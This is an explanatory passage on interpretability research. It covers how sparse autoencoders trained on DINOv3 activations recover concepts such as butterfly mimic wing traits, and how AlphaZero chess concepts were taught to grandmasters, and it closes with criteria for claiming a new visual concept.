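In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) first tested how well different methods recover known concepts from DINOv3 without labels. For 26 percent of the region classes in ADE20K, a basic SAE had a latent that matched the class reasonably well (an average precision of at least 0.3). The figure was 8 percent for principal component analysis, an older method for finding directions, and 58 percent for an SAE that combined the Matryoshka and TopK rules. The SAEs' lead over principal component analysis may come partly from having 16,384 directions to choose from, compared with 256. On photos of fish, the SAE matched common body parts better than rare ones, which suggests it may be less useful for discovering rare traits.

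The main case study concerns *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene*, two butterfly species that mimic each other's wing patterns so closely that they can look almost identical. Beattie and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3 activations from 24,800 images and looked for latents that separate the two species in three pairs of subspecies. For each image, they recorded the latent's highest activation on any patch. They then scored the latent by

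$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

Pairing each of the n₁ images of one subspecies with each of the n₂ images of the other gives n₁n₂ pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the image of a chosen subspecies has the higher value. If that happens in 90 percent of pairs, selectivity is 0.8. A latent that doesn't separate the subspecies at all scores 0.

A co-author who knows the butterflies' wing patterns examined the top five latents for each pair. Depending on the pair, 60 to 100 percent of them matched traits that biologists already use to tell the mimics apart, so 11 to 13 of the 15 matched in total. The best latents for the three pairs responded to the hindwing fringe, the shape of the hindwing rays, and the position of the red forewing patch. The butterfly labelled *melpomene* that most strongly activated the hindwing-ray latent turned out to be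 an *erato*.

Beattie and colleagues call this rediscovery and leave finding new traits to future work. The expert wasn't independent of the study, and knowing the traits makes it easier to see them in a latent's images. Still, the result shows that a ranking based only on subspecies labels can bring useful latents to the top of a very long list.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

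A chess study shows how researchers could test whether people can learn something new from a model. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The concepts were directions in AlphaZero's activations, which they found without human labels. The study used neither SAEs nor images.

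The researchers filtered AlphaZero's concepts before showing them to anyone. They tested whether each concept was informative by trying to teach it to another AI agent, and whether it was new by comparing the patterns in AlphaZero's games with those in human games. Four of the world's top grandmasters then studied examples of the remaining concepts, and all four performed better afterwards.

Four people are a small sample, and some of the improvement could come from practice with this kind of task. A group that studied unrelated positions for the same length of time would help to separate the effect of practice from that of learning the concept. But the design has a major advantage for concepts without words, because nobody had to put the concept into a sentence. The grandmasters learned from examples, and their performance showed whether they had learned.

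The same test would work for a vision latent. People would first try to sort new images by whether the latent is active, then study example images and sort another set. A control group would do the same but study examples of a different latent. If only the first group improves, its members have learned something about this latent, whether or not they can explain it.

### What a claim of discovery should show

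A researcher needs evidence on each point in the table to claim that an unnamed latent represents a new visual concept. The right column applies these points to the latent for hindwing rays that Beattie and colleagues found.

| Requirement | Latent for hindwing rays |
|---|---|
| A thorough search finds no adequate label. | Not met. The expert recognised a known trait. |
| Similar latents appear with other seeds and settings. | Partly met. Similar latents ranked very highly in other SAEs, but the paper doesn't give the similarity between their directions. |
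| Editing the latent changes the model's output more than editing random directions does. | Not tested. Selectivity only shows that the latent's activity differs between subspecies. |
| People who study its images sort new ones better than a control group. | Not tested. One expert judged the latent by looking at images. |
| The pattern holds on images from another source. | Not tested. The mislabelled butterfly is encouraging, but it comes from the same collection. |

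This latent can't be a concept without words, since biologists had already described the trait. The two to four top-ranked latents that the expert didn't match to a known trait are better candidates. They may respond to a real difference between the wings that nobody has described, or to lighting or mounting, if either differs between the subspecies. A good first test would be to photograph new specimens of both subspecies under the same conditions, because a latent that responds only to lighting or mounting should no longer separate them.
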